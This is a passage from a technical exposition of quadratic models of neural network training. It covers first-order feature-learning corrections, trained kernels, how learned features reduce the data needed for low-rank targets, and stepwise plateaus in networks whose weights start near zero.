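|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, very small steps | −1.6ζ | 2.920 | 2.916 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | −2.0ζ | 2.900 | 2.902 |
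| Gradient descent, η = 0.2 | −2.8ζ | 2.860 | 2.873 |
| Smallest weights that fit | −0.4ζ | 2.980 | 2.945 |

The last row shows the result of adding a tiny penalty on the squared length of the weights to the loss. For a linear model, this penalty would give the same weights as gradient descent from zero. Here it gives different weights, even though all four methods fit the training example perfectly.

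The coefficient C grows without limit as the learning rate approaches the critical rate, which is 0.4 in the example. Near that rate, the error changes sign at every step and shrinks slowly, so the weights move back and forth many times along features that have already changed direction. The first-order formula is useless near the critical rate, even if its correction is very small at lower rates.

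In his talk on these models, Roberts lists the two properties that neural networks share with other nonlinear models, which are that their predictions depend on the training method and their features change during training. In this calculation, the training method affects the predictions through the path the parameters take, and that path matters only because the features change along it.

### The trained kernel

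Roberts and Yaida also rewrite the prediction so that it resembles ordinary kernel regression. They start from the kernel of the effective features at the end of training, which to first order is

k_end(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + Σᵢ [μ(x; x′, xᵢ) + μ(x′; x, xᵢ)] aᵢ

The trained kernel is the average of the kernels at the start and at the end:

k♯(x, x′) = ½ [k(x, x′) + k_end(x, x′)]

The average appears because the output of a quadratic model is exactly ½θ·[φ(x) + φᴱ(x; θ)]. For the same reason, a car that accelerates steadily from rest covers a distance equal to the time multiplied by the average of its initial and final speeds. If K♯ is the matrix of trained kernels between the training inputs, the prediction becomes

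z(x) ≈ Σᵢⱼ k♯(x, xᵢ)(K♯⁻¹)ᵢⱼ yⱼ

The trained kernel depends on the labels, so this expression is not linear in them, although it looks linear. A model with several outputs has a different trained kernel for each one, because each output has its own labels.

In the example, the kernel of the training input with itself starts at 5 and ends at about 5 + 32ζ, so the trained kernel is 5 + 16ζ. Between the inputs 1 and 2, the trained kernel is 3 + 8ζ. The prediction at x = 1 is therefore 5(3 + 8ζ)/(5 + 16ζ), or about 3 − 1.6ζ.

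This is the answer for gradient descent with very small steps. Roberts and Yaida present the trained kernel as a rewriting of direct optimisation, but direct optimisation gives 3 − 2.8ζ. The rewriting is correct to first order if the features of the new input are a combination of the training features, because the extra term for gradient descent then vanishes and the algorithm makes no difference at this order. For other inputs, the trained-kernel formula corresponds to Cᵢⱼ = ½aᵢaⱼ, which matches gradient descent with small steps when there is one training example, but generally not when there are several. The trained kernel is still useful for understanding how learned features enter a prediction, but the nearly-kernel formula is safer for calculations.

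### Where the expansion stops working

For the correction to be small, the effective features must change little over all of training, compared with the features at the start. A small ζ alone does not ensure this, because doubling all the labels has the same effect on the predictions, relative to the size of the labels, as doubling ζ.

With ζ = 0.05 and very small steps, the training input's kernel rises from 5 to about 6.7, and the first-order prediction at x = 1 is wrong by 0.004. With ζ = 1, the kernel rises to about 44, and the first-order prediction is 1.4, while the exact one is about 2.23. The correction has the right sign but is twice as large as it should be.

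Higher-order corrections don't necessarily help. Take a model with one weight, z = θ + (ζ/2)θ², and one target y. Its kernel is (1 + ζθ)², which starts at 1 and ends at 1 + 2ζy if the model fits the target. The weight that does this is

θ = (√(1 + 2ζy) − 1)/ζ

The power series of this expression in ζ converges only if 2ζy lies between −1 and 1, so the final kernel must lie between 0 and 2. If training more than doubles the kernel, adding more terms eventually makes the answer worse, even though an exact solution exists. If 2ζy is below −1, no weight fits the target.

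The method also requires the initial kernel K to be invertible. A two-layer linear network expanded around zero weights has φ(x) = 0, so K is zero and there is no linear solution to correct.

### A proposal to test whether learned features help

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully suggested a use for this solution. They built a simple setting that produces scaling laws, in which a model's error on new data falls as a power of the number of weights or training examples. Each input comes from a large set of hidden variables whose variances follow a power law, and the label is a random linear combination of those variables. A linear model with N random features learns from T examples.

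They calculated that, for large N and T, the average test error of this linear model falls as a power law in either number until the other becomes the limiting factor. The result is symmetric in N and T, so their exponents are equal, whereas early measurements on language models had found unequal ones. The linear model's features are fixed, and they wanted to know whether learned features would change these results.

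Their proposal was to replace the linear model with a quadratic one and use the first-order solution. Let z_quad be the correction to the prediction divided by ζ. At ζ = 0, the test loss then changes with ζ at the rate

dL/dζ = average over test inputs of z_quad(x) · (z_lin(x) − y(x))

The sign condition in the previous section comes from this expression. Maloney, Roberts and Sully derived the expression but did not average it over their power-law data and random features. That would have required specifying the statistics of ψ, including its correlation with φ, which they expected to matter because the two are correlated in real networks. They also noted that finding the best value of ζ requires solving to the next order. They thought the quadratic term might produce unequal exponents because it breaks the symmetry between N and T, but this remains a conjecture.

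The proposed average of dL/dζ is also exactly zero as long as ψ does not depend on the labels. Changing the sign of every label changes the sign of z_lin − y but not of z_quad, which is quadratic in the labels, so dL/dζ changes sign. The label weights in their setting are distributed symmetrically around zero, so every task is as likely as its negative and their contributions to the average cancel.

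Learned features can still help in that setting, because a small ζ of the right sign reduces the error on any single dataset where the derivative is not zero. The average benefit of choosing ζ separately for each dataset depends on the typical square of the derivative and on the second-order terms, neither of which the proposal covers.

### Later calculations

Nobody appears to have published the full calculation. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024) extended the solution of the linear model to regularisation of any strength, but kept its features fixed. It points out that a model can apparently follow scaling laws without learning features. A quadratic version would therefore have to show that learned features change the exponents or the size of the error.

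The closest attempt is by Bordelon, Pehlevan and Bahri, in *Statistical physics of regression with quadratic models*, a talk from March 2024. They studied how the error of a quadratic model depends on the number of examples, using the replica method, which averages over random datasets. To track training, they used dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces many interacting weights with a few equations for their typical behaviour. Neither technique in principle requires a small quadratic term, so both could apply where the expansion fails. The abstract describes the methods but gives no results, and no paper reporting them seems to have followed.

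Other researchers have obtained scaling laws for two-layer networks whose activation squares its input. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) analysed gradient-based training of such networks in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out how the error depends on the number of examples and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) also studies the effect of width. If only the inner weights train, these networks have φ(x) = 0, so their quadratic term is not a small correction to a linear model.

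*Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction* (2026) describes another theory, of a different model, by Bordelon and colleagues, in which feature learning does improve the exponents for training time and computation. It improves them for targets outside the function space of the initial tangent kernel, which the linear model could match exactly only with infinitely large weights.

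## How much data learned features save

In the previous section's setting, the first-order effect of a quadratic term on the error averages out to zero, so a stronger case for learned features requires targets on which they reliably help. Theorists measure that help by sample complexity, the number of training examples a model needs to bring its error on new data below a fixed level. For some targets, a quadratic model provably needs far fewer examples than a fixed kernel.

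These targets have low rank, meaning they depend on the input x through only a few directions. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²], so it depends on two directions no matter how many coordinates x has. A kernel that treats all coordinates alike gives equal weight to every product of two different coordinates, and 1,000 coordinates have 499,500 such products. A model that can change the directions of its features needs to find only two directions, each specified by 1,000 numbers.

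### Cancelling the linear term with random signs

In a wide network, the weights move so little that learning normally happens entirely through the linear term. Bai and Lee (2019), in *Beyond Linearization*, found a way to suppress the linear term so that the network learns through the quadratic term instead.

Their network has one hidden layer of m units and trains only the inner weights. Unit i starts with inner weights uᵢ, which training changes by wᵢ, and it has a fixed outer weight aᵢ of +1 or −1. The units start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero and the Taylor series is

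f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ [σ′(uᵢ·x)(wᵢ·x) + ½σ″(uᵢ·x)(wᵢ·x)² + …]

Multiplying each wᵢ by a random sign also multiplies each unit's linear term by that sign, but it leaves the quadratic term unchanged because the sign is squared. If each wᵢ has a length of about m^(−1/4), which is longer than the m^(−1/2) of lazy training, the quadratic terms add up to order 1. The linear terms mostly cancel because their signs are random, leaving a sum of order m^(−1/4). With 10,000 units, the linear part is about 0.1, whereas without the random signs it could be as large as 10. Higher-order terms also vanish as the width grows.

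Bai and Lee minimise the loss averaged over all choices of signs, plus a penalty that limits the lengths of the wᵢ. In practice, this means drawing new signs at every training step, so their theorems apply to a modified training method, not to ordinary gradient descent.

The averaged loss is not convex, so training could in principle get stuck, but this provably doesn't happen if the network is wide enough. At any point where the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, the loss is at most slightly higher than that of the best quadratic model with weights of limited size. Gradient descent with added noise can find such points efficiently.

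Their second theorem bounds the gap between training and test loss. For inputs of length 1, and leaving out logarithms and terms that vanish with width, the gap is at most about

B²M/√n

Here n is the number of examples, B measures the size of the weights, and M² is the largest share of the inputs' total squared length that lies along any one direction. If the inputs are spread evenly over d dimensions, M² is about 1/d. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to B⁴M², so an even spread reduces it by a factor of d. This is because each unit works along a single direction wᵢ, so it can fit random errors in the labels only if many of them line up along one direction. When the inputs are spread evenly, there is no such direction.

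Bai and Lee apply the theorems to three targets. The table is for evenly spread inputs and leaves out constant and logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy.

| Target | Quadratic model | Fixed tangent kernel | Status of the kernel's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (β·x)ᵖ | Np/d | N | Upper bound |
| x₁x₂, with inputs of ±1 | d | d² | Proved lower bound |
| xᵀAx, where A has rank r | dr² | d²r² | Upper bound |

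The quadratic model is proven to need less data only in the middle row, and this result relies on a lower bound that Wei and colleagues established for a noisy version of the task. In the other rows, the kernel might do better than its bound. The last row's bound, dr², also becomes uninformative as the rank r grows. A symmetric matrix A has about d²/2 distinct entries, so without noise, about that many examples are enough to solve for it directly. With d = 1,000, dr² exceeds this number once r passes 22.

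The same trick can make a later term of the series dominate. To isolate the term of order k, Bai and Lee multiply the weight changes in each pair of units by two different random numbers. The averages of the first k − 1 powers of these numbers must agree, and the averages of their kth powers must differ by 1. For k = 2, one number can be a random sign and the other zero. The number of examples needed to learn a polynomial of degree k or higher can then be up to dᵏ⁻¹ times smaller than the kernel's bound. These results cover what the higher-order models can represent and how well they generalise, but the optimisation theorem covers only the quadratic case.

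### Putting a fixed random layer underneath

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding Hierarchical Learning*, gave the quadratic model a different input. They first passed x through a fixed layer of random units, then whitened its outputs, rescaling and mixing them so that they were spread evenly in all directions. Whitening keeps M small. They then trained the quadratic term of Bai and Lee's series on the whitened outputs.

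The targets are sums of a few terms of the form (β·x)ᵖ. If the inputs are spread roughly evenly over a sphere, the model needs about d^⌈p/2⌉ examples, where ⌈p/2⌉ is p/2 rounded up. The best known upper bound for the quadratic model on raw inputs is about dᵖ⁻¹ examples.

For p = 4, these bounds are d² and d³. On raw inputs, each unit contributes (wᵢ·x)² multiplied by the fixed function σ″(uᵢ·x). The trained part supplies two of the four powers in (β·x)⁴, and a combination of many fixed functions must supply the other two. This requires large weights, which need more data. A random layer of about d² units can express (β·x)² as a weighted sum of its outputs. The quadratic term squares this sum, which gives (β·x)⁴ with much smaller weights.

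| Model, p = 4 | Examples | Scale for d = 100 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic model on a random layer | d² | 10,000 | Upper bound |
| Quadratic model on raw inputs | d³ | 1 million | Upper bound |
| Infinitely wide tangent kernel, with or without the random layer | d⁴ | 100 million | Lower bound |

The gap between the first and last rows is proved. If the number of examples grows more slowly than d⁴, the kernel's squared error stays almost as high as that of always predicting zero. Nobody has shown that the quadratic model on raw inputs needs d³ examples, so the evidence that the random layer helps that model is still only a comparison of upper bounds.

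The proved gap is harder to interpret because it compares a lower bound for squared error with upper bounds for losses with limited slope, such as the logistic loss. The lower bound also requires a target with no components of degree below four. The target (β·x)⁴ has lower-degree components, which a kernel can learn from fewer examples, but subtracting them leaves another low-rank polynomial that the quadratic model can still learn.

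The kernel needs about d⁴ examples with or without the random layer. In this comparison, depth helps only when the features above the random layer can change during training.

### Weight decay as a preference for low rank

The bounds so far hide unknown constants. For networks that square their input, theorists can calculate the number of examples exactly in the limit of high dimension. These networks train only the inner weights, which form the rows of a matrix W with m rows and d columns. After subtracting the average output, the network computes

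f(x) = (xᵀSx − Tr S)/√d, with S = WᵀW/√(md)

The output depends on W only through S, and it is linear in S. If the entries of S were the weights, this would be a linear model whose fixed features are the products xᵢxⱼ. The network differs from that model in the effect of weight decay.

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is proportional to Tr S, the sum of the eigenvalues of S. Since S has no negative eigenvalues, Tr S is also its nuclear norm, the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. In the linear model, the same kind of penalty would sum the squared eigenvalues instead.

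A single eigenvalue s that would equal b without a penalty shows the difference. In the network, we minimise (s − b)² + s, which gives s = b − ½, or zero if b is less than ½. In the linear model, we minimise (s − b)² + s², which gives s = b/2. For a strong direction with b = 3 and a weak one with b = 0.4, the network's eigenvalues are 2.5 and 0, while the linear model's are 1.5 and 0.2. The network's penalty therefore favours low-rank matrices, which have few nonzero eigenvalues.

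*The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on Gaussian inputs has this effect. In the limit, the trained matrix S has the same eigenvalues as a matrix made by adding random symmetric noise to the target's matrix, subtracting a constant from every eigenvalue, and setting any negative ones to zero. Two equations determine the noise level and the constant. The theorem requires at least d hidden units, and at that width the loss has no bad local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. In 300 dimensions, the errors from gradient descent closely matched the predicted ones.

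### Counting the examples exactly

In their setting, another squared-activation network with m* hidden units generates the targets. The following results assume no label noise and vanishingly small weight decay. If m* is at least d, the trained network recovers the target exactly from d²/2 examples, about one for each distinct entry of S, and low rank does not reduce the number needed. If m* is much smaller than d, about 3m*d examples are enough.

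With 1,000 input dimensions and a target of 10 units, learned features reduce the number of examples needed from 500,000 to 30,000. Learning starts abruptly as the number of examples grows. With up to 5,000 examples, the network does no better than a constant prediction. Its error falls to 89% of the constant prediction's error at 10,000 examples and 31% at 20,000.

A kernel whose features are the products xᵢxⱼ does not benefit from the target's low rank. On average, its minimum-norm fit to n noiseless examples captures a fraction n/(d²/2) of the target, whatever the rank. With 30,000 examples, it would capture 6% of a target that the network recovers completely.

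The training data alone determine the right network only when there are at least about d²/4 examples, or 250,000 here. Between 30,000 and 250,000 examples, many networks fit the data perfectly, and training finds the correct one because of the slight weight decay.

Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with fewer than d hidden units, trained in very small steps. For a target of width 0.3d, their formulas give these requirements for exact recovery:

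| Trained model | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Width 0.3d, slight weight decay | 0.255d² |
| Any width above 0.54d, slight weight decay | 0.327d² |
| Any width above 0.65d, no weight decay | 0.378d² (conjectured) |
| Fixed kernel on the products xᵢxⱼ | 0.5d² |

Extra units raise the number of examples needed by up to 28%, and widening the network beyond that point does not raise it further. Even without weight decay, the wide network needs less data than the kernel, because its positive outer weights rule out negative eigenvalues, which the target does not have. This restriction helps only a little when the target is very narrow. For the target with 10 units, a wide network without weight decay would need about 250,000 examples, so most of the saving comes from weight decay.

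Martin and colleagues derived these results partly with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, and replaced the products of inputs with Gaussian matrices. Their simulations, mostly in 100 dimensions, support both steps. The simulations also show that the final error depends strongly on the size of the initial weights when there is no weight decay and there are too few examples to determine a unique solution.

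### Targets with many weak directions

A target with exactly ten directions is a convenient extreme. Defilippis and colleagues studied targets whose ith largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−γ), so that a few directions matter a lot and many matter a little. With noisy labels and well-chosen weight decay, the error of a wide network falls as

(n/d)^(−1 + 1/(2γ))

over a broad range of sample sizes, and no method can achieve a better rate. For γ = 1, four times as many examples halve the error. The improvement starts once n is well above d. For evenly spread inputs, the kernel lower bound with p = 2 implies that a fixed kernel learns almost nothing about such a target until n is close to d². If the weight decay is too weak, the network eventually starts to fit the label noise, and its error rises again as n approaches d².

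Limiting the width can replace weight decay, because a network with m units cannot represent a matrix S of rank above m. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* finds that, under mild conditions, a well-chosen width reaches the best possible rate. Training a wide network and then keeping only the largest eigenvalues of S also reaches this rate. The data savings therefore come from low rank, and weight decay is one of several ways to get it. This analysis is also partly heuristic, because limiting the rank makes the problem non-convex and the existing proofs no longer apply.

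Ben Arous and colleagues proved related results for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, without weight decay. Their method keeps the hidden units' weight vectors orthogonal, and the labels have no noise. The network learns the directions one after another, strongest first, and the time to learn each is inversely proportional to its strength. The alignment with each direction jumps, but with many directions the jumps add up to a smooth power law in the total error. If γ = 1, ten times as many examples reduce the error about tenfold, until the network's width prevents further improvement. For r equally strong directions, the number of examples needed matches the information-theoretic limit up to logarithmic factors.

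### Whether the savings carry over to natural data

The largest savings require inputs spread evenly across directions, which is rare in natural data. In photographs, broad patterns such as overall brightness account for much of the variation. If one direction accounts for 30% of the inputs' squared length, M² is at least 0.3, and Bai and Lee's bound improves by at most about threefold instead of by a factor of d. A kernel also tends to do better on such data, because there are effectively fewer directions to search.

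The exact theories also assume that the target is quadratic. Erba and colleagues point out that any higher-order part of the target acts as noise for a squared-activation network. They expect that the assumption of Gaussian inputs can be relaxed somewhat, but not to arbitrary data. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* does not claim that its exponents apply to realistic deep networks. It does cite a result closer to practice, that a single attention head (the component of a language model that relates words to one another) follows the same scaling laws as the wide quadratic network when the head's internal width is at least d.

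Evidence from natural images is less direct. Chizat and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 used a single dataset size, so we cannot tell from it how many more images the fixed-feature methods would have needed to match ordinary training.

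## Quadratic models from networks that start near zero weights

The squared-activation networks in the previous section are quadratic models by design. Many ordinary layers also become quadratic models when all their weights are close to zero, and training often stalls in that region before the loss suddenly drops. *Neural Quadratic Forms*, by Ziyin, Xu, Poggio and Chuang, uses this approximation to explain the stalls and the drops. It expands the network around exactly zero weights, where the linear term vanishes, whereas Zhu and colleagues expanded around the random initial weights, where the output has a sizeable linear term.

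### The leading form near zero

In a layer with m units and p weights per unit, the weights of unit j form column wⱼ of a p × m matrix W. The derivation needs three properties. Swapping the weights of two units must leave the output unchanged. The output must be three times continuously differentiable in the weights. When all the weights of a unit are zero, the gradient with respect to those weights must also be zero, whatever the values of the other units' weights.

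This last property removes the linear term of the Taylor series. It also removes every second derivative that mixes two units, because the gradient for one unit at zero stays at zero as another unit changes. That leaves one p × p block of second derivatives for each unit, and all the blocks are equal because the units are interchangeable. If A(x) is half of this block, then

f(x; W) = f(x; 0) + Σⱼ wⱼᵀA(x)wⱼ + … = f(x; 0) + Tr[WWᵀA(x)] + …

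The omitted terms are cubic or higher. Ziyin and colleagues call A(x) the structure matrix, and it contains all the details of the architecture. In the notation of the earlier sections, φ(x) = 0 and ζψ(x) has m copies of 2A(x) along its diagonal. An activation with σ(0) ≠ 0 violates the gradient condition and adds terms that depend on the sum of the units' weights, which Ziyin and colleagues treat separately.

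### Structure matrices of common layers

For a two-layer network f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼσ(uⱼ·x) with σ(0) = 0, each unit has the weights wⱼ = (uⱼ, vⱼ). The second derivative with respect to vⱼ is zero. The one with respect to uⱼ is proportional to vⱼ, so it also vanishes at zero weights. Only the mixed derivative survives, and it equals σ′(0)x. Writing the blocks row by row,

A(x) = (σ′(0)/2) [0, x; xᵀ, 0]

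Multiplying this out gives wⱼᵀA(x)wⱼ = σ′(0)vⱼ(uⱼ·x), so near zero the network behaves like a two-layer linear network, which is an exact quadratic model.

An attention head takes a token x and a context of N tokens. Its query matrix Q and key matrix K give each context token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into N positive fractions that add up to 1. The head averages the context tokens using these fractions, and a value matrix V and a readout vector v turn the average into an output. When Q and K are near zero, all the scores are near zero and every fraction is close to 1/N. The leading term of the output is then v·Vx̄, where x̄ is the average of the context tokens. The scores depend on the product of Q and K, and their effect on the output is multiplied by v and V, so the query and key weights first appear in quartic terms, which are products of four weights.

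| Layer | Leading term for one unit |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network | σ′(0) v(u·x) |
| Convolution with sum pooling | σ′(0) v(u·x_sum), where x_sum is the sum of all image patches |
| Attention head | v·Vx̄ |
| Attention head that trains only Q and K | (Kc)·(Qx)/√k, where c depends on the context and k is the number of rows of Q |
| Squared activation | (w·x)² |

If all the weights of an attention head start at about 0.01, the gradients for v and V are of order 0.01, but those for Q and K are of order 0.01³, or one in a million. The value and readout weights therefore grow first. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds the same sequence in its analysis of attention, where the query and key weights stay near their initial size throughout the first stage of training.

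*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) links long plateaus in transformers on algorithmic tasks to slow learning of the attention pattern, but leaves open why that learning is slow. The quartic order may be part of the reason, though it slows learning strongly only if the weights start small.

### Why training depends only on WWᵀ

Under squared loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is HW, where H = 2 Σᵢ rᵢA(xᵢ) and the sum runs over the training examples. In the limit of very small steps, W changes at the rate −HW. The matrix M = WWᵀ then follows

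dM/dt = −(HM + MH)

If the output is zero at zero weights, the residuals are rᵢ = Tr[MA(xᵢ)] − yᵢ. The residuals, and therefore H, depend on the weights only through M, so we can follow all of training without knowing the individual weights.

M has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries at any width. With 20 inputs and one output, each unit has 21 weights, so M has 231 distinct entries even if the layer has 10,000 units and 210,000 weights. Ziyin and colleagues also prove that a quadratic form with 22 units can reproduce the training predictions of one with 10,000 units at every step, once the structure matrix and the learning rate are rescaled. The proof does not extend to the original network, whose higher-order terms depend on more than M.

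The tangent kernel also depends only on M:

K(x, x′) = 4 Tr[A(x)A(x′)M]

For f = uv, the kernel is u² + v². A network whose weights start near zero has a tiny kernel at first, so its outputs barely change until the weights have grown. In lazy training, the kernel has its full size from the start.

### Competing logistic growth

The equation for M has no general solution, but it becomes much simpler if the matrices A(xᵢ) for all training examples share the same eigenvectors. Let λᵢₖ be the eigenvalue of A(xᵢ) for eigenvector k, and let sₖ be the sum of the squared weights along that eigenvector, which is a diagonal entry of M in the shared basis. The output on example i is Σₖ λᵢₖsₖ, and the sizes sₖ change according to

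dsₖ/dt = sₖ(gₖ − Σₗ Cₖₗsₗ)

where gₖ = 4 Σᵢ λᵢₖyᵢ and Cₖₗ = 4 Σᵢ λᵢₖλᵢₗ. The growth rate gₖ is large if the contribution of eigenvector k correlates strongly with the targets. The coefficient Cₖₗ measures how much two contributions overlap on the training data. Ecologists use the same equations, called generalised Lotka–Volterra equations, for species that compete for resources.

While all the sizes are small, each one grows or shrinks exponentially at its own rate gₖ. If different eigenvectors do not overlap, each size with a positive rate follows a logistic curve and levels off at gₖ/Cₖₖ:

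sₖ(t) = gₖsₖ(0) / [Cₖₖsₖ(0) + (gₖ − Cₖₖsₖ(0))e^(−gₖt)]

For example, in the model f = uv with a positive target y, the two sizes are ½(u + v)² and ½(u − v)², with growth rates 2y and −2y. When the weights start small, their difference shrinks while their sum grows, so u and v become nearly equal and the output follows a logistic curve.

Shared eigenvectors are a strong requirement. In a two-layer network with one output, the structure matrices of two inputs share eigenvectors only if the inputs are parallel, which can be shown by multiplying the matrices in both orders. Diagonal linear networks, whose output is a sum of input coordinates multiplied by squared weights, meet the requirement.

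*Neural Quadratic Forms* also derives logistic growth for two-layer linear networks with several outputs, but under different conditions. The inputs must be evenly spread, the two layers must start balanced, and the weights must start aligned with the singular vectors of the correlation between inputs and targets. These vectors come in pairs of an input direction and an output direction, ranked by how strongly the two directions correlate.

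Small random weights do not start aligned, but they become nearly aligned before the loss changes much. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove this for the early phase of training in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. If the weights start at size ε and the two strongest correlations have singular values s₁ and s₂, then by the time the weights along the leading pair of singular vectors reach order 1, the rest have only reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For ε = 10⁻⁴ and s₂ half of s₁, this is 0.01.

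### Smaller starting weights, longer plateaus

Suppose there are two eigenvectors with growth rates 1 and 0.5. Each has a competition coefficient of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the sizes level off at 1 and 0.5. We can say that a size switches on when it reaches half its final value. If both start at s(0), the logistic formula gives a switch-on time of

t* = (1/g) ln(g/s(0) − 1)

For s(0) = 10⁻⁴, this is ln(9,999) ≈ 9.2 for the faster one and 2 ln(4,999) ≈ 17.0 for the slower one. Each takes a time of 4.4/g to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, however small it was at the start. The last column of the table shows the time between the end of the first rise and the beginning of the second.

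| Starting size s(0) | First switch-on | Second switch-on | Quiet interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 7.8 | None, the rises overlap |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 35.5 | 10.4 |

The first rise removes 80% of the removable loss and the second removes the other 20%. From a start of 10⁻⁸, the loss therefore stays near its initial value, drops to about a fifth of it, levels off again and then drops a second time. From a start of 10⁻², the same equations give one continuous decline. Switch-on times grow in proportion to ln(1/s(0)), so the gap between the switch-on times for any two different growth rates becomes arbitrarily long as the starting weights shrink.

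The sizes are sums of squared weights, so a starting size of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a single weight of 0.01. Ziyin and colleagues ran gradient descent on a quadratic form with five growth rates, each half the previous one, from a starting size of 10⁻⁵. The sizes followed the logistic formula, which gives a time of about 140 for the last switch-on, twelve times as late as the first.

Overlap between eigenvectors can delay the growth of the slower one or prevent it. If the two in the example compete with each other with a coefficient of 0.3, the slower one grows at a rate of 0.2 once the faster one has levelled off at 1. Starting from 10⁻⁴, it switches on at about time 25 instead of 17. With a coefficient of 0.6, its growth rate turns negative and it never switches on. The independent steps in the table therefore depend on the training data as well as on small starting weights.

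### How many steps can add up to a power law

A training curve made of thousands of small steps can look smooth. Suppose that the growth rate of eigenvector k is proportional to k^(−a), and that learning it removes an amount of loss proportional to k^(−b), with b greater than 1. Switch-on times are inversely proportional to growth rates, so by time t the model has learned the eigenvectors up to about k = t^(1/a), in suitable units. The remaining loss is the sum of l^(−b) over all l above k, which is proportional to k^(−(b − 1)). In terms of time, this is

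remaining loss ∝ t^(−(b − 1)/a)

In one simulation by Ziyin and colleagues, a was 0.8 and b was 2, so the predicted exponent was 1.25, meaning that ten times as much training would cut the loss about 18-fold. Gradient descent on 1,000 eigenvectors matched this exponent until few eigenvectors were left to learn. The measured curve was slightly steeper than predicted because the starting weights were not infinitely small.

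The paper acknowledges that the power laws in k are assumptions. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) also obtains a smooth scaling law from many abrupt transitions by assuming that the strengths of the target's components follow a power law. Neither analysis explains why natural data should have a power-law spectrum.

Another experiment in *Neural Quadratic Forms* shows how much the predictions depend on this assumption. It used a tanh network in which each of 64 hidden units received its own cosine wave as input. The wave amplitudes and target coefficients followed power laws. The loss fell with the predicted exponents, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.33 across three choices of amplitudes. The loss of an ordinary tanh network with 256 units, trained on the raw input, did not follow a power law.

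These exponents describe how the loss changes over time within a single run. The paper does not predict the scaling laws discussed earlier, which concern the number of weights or training examples.

### Tests at small and large starting weights

Ziyin and colleagues compared four kinds of layer with their quadratic forms: a two-layer tanh network, a convolutional layer, an attention head with only its query and key weights trained, and full multi-head attention. They trained each with plain gradient descent, with momentum, and with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Each layer had eight outputs and was trained on 600 examples. They generated the targets from a quadratic form with four components of strength 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, and tracked how much of each component the layer had learned.

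With starting weights of scale 0.01, the layers and their quadratic forms agreed almost exactly in all twelve combinations, including those with Adam, which the theory does not cover. At a scale of 0.2, they visibly diverged.

The tanh network shows why. It has 20 Gaussian inputs. If they have variance 1, starting weights with a scale of 0.01 give u·x a typical size of 0.01 × √20 ≈ 0.045, where tanh differs from a straight line by less than 0.1%. At a scale of 0.2, the typical size is 0.89, but tanh(0.89) is only 0.71, so the quadratic form overestimates the activation by about 25%. A scale of 0.2 is not unusually large, since a common rule sets the standard deviation of the starting weights to one over the square root of the number of inputs, which is 0.22 here.

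The small-weight runs still agree at the end of training, when the output is no longer small, probably because each of the 64 units produces only a small part of it. If the two layers grow equally, fitting all four components brings the typical size of u·x to only about 0.17, where tanh is still within about 1% of a straight line.

The targets in this comparison also favour the approximation, because a quadratic form generated them. In a harder test, another tanh network with 100 hidden units generated the targets. The tanh network and its quadratic form started with weights of scale 0.001 and matched for only the first 100 of 2,000 steps. An attention head with trained query and key weights gave a similar result. The paper also reports plateaus that the quadratic form does not reproduce, and attributes them to cubic and higher-order terms.

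One test on real data had the models classify 4,000 handwritten digits as odd or even. With initial weights at a scale of 0.01, a tanh network, a convolutional layer and an attention layer each had nearly the same training loss and test accuracy as their quadratic forms. The tanh network's quadratic form is linear in the pixels, so the network did no better than a linear classifier over this training run. The agreement supports the approximation, but it is weak evidence that the approximation captures what makes neural networks useful.

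### How universal the form is

Ziyin and colleagues call the leading form universal because layers with very different designs share it and differ only in A(x). The result is correct under its assumptions, but these layers may still learn differently, and the form may leave out the part of the network that matters for the task.

For a smooth two-layer network with one output, the quadratic form is

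f(x) = σ′(0)(Σⱼ vⱼuⱼ)·x

This quadratic form is linear in the input x for any width and activation, so it cannot fit a nonlinear target. Take the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The form can learn x₁, but no linear function of the inputs correlates with x₁x₂x₃, so it leaves half of the target's variance unexplained. A wide tanh network can represent both parts, but it has to learn the product through terms that the quadratic form omits. In the test with 100 hidden units, a linear function can explain about three quarters of the variance of a typical target, so even a perfectly trained quadratic form would leave about a quarter unexplained.

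The quadratic form has nothing to learn from a target with no linear part, such as x₁x₂x₃. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) therefore require the target to correlate linearly with the input when they calculate how long the weights of smooth networks stay near zero.

Their results also restrict where the prediction of stepwise learning applies. When a smooth, fully connected network has a single output, all the components of the target that correlate with the input start to grow together in fixed proportions, so the network leaves the region near zero once rather than in stages. The four layers compared above had eight outputs each, so this restriction did not apply to them. The quadratic form with five growth rates and the cosine-wave network each had one output, but their components could still grow at separate rates because different weights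 controlled different components.

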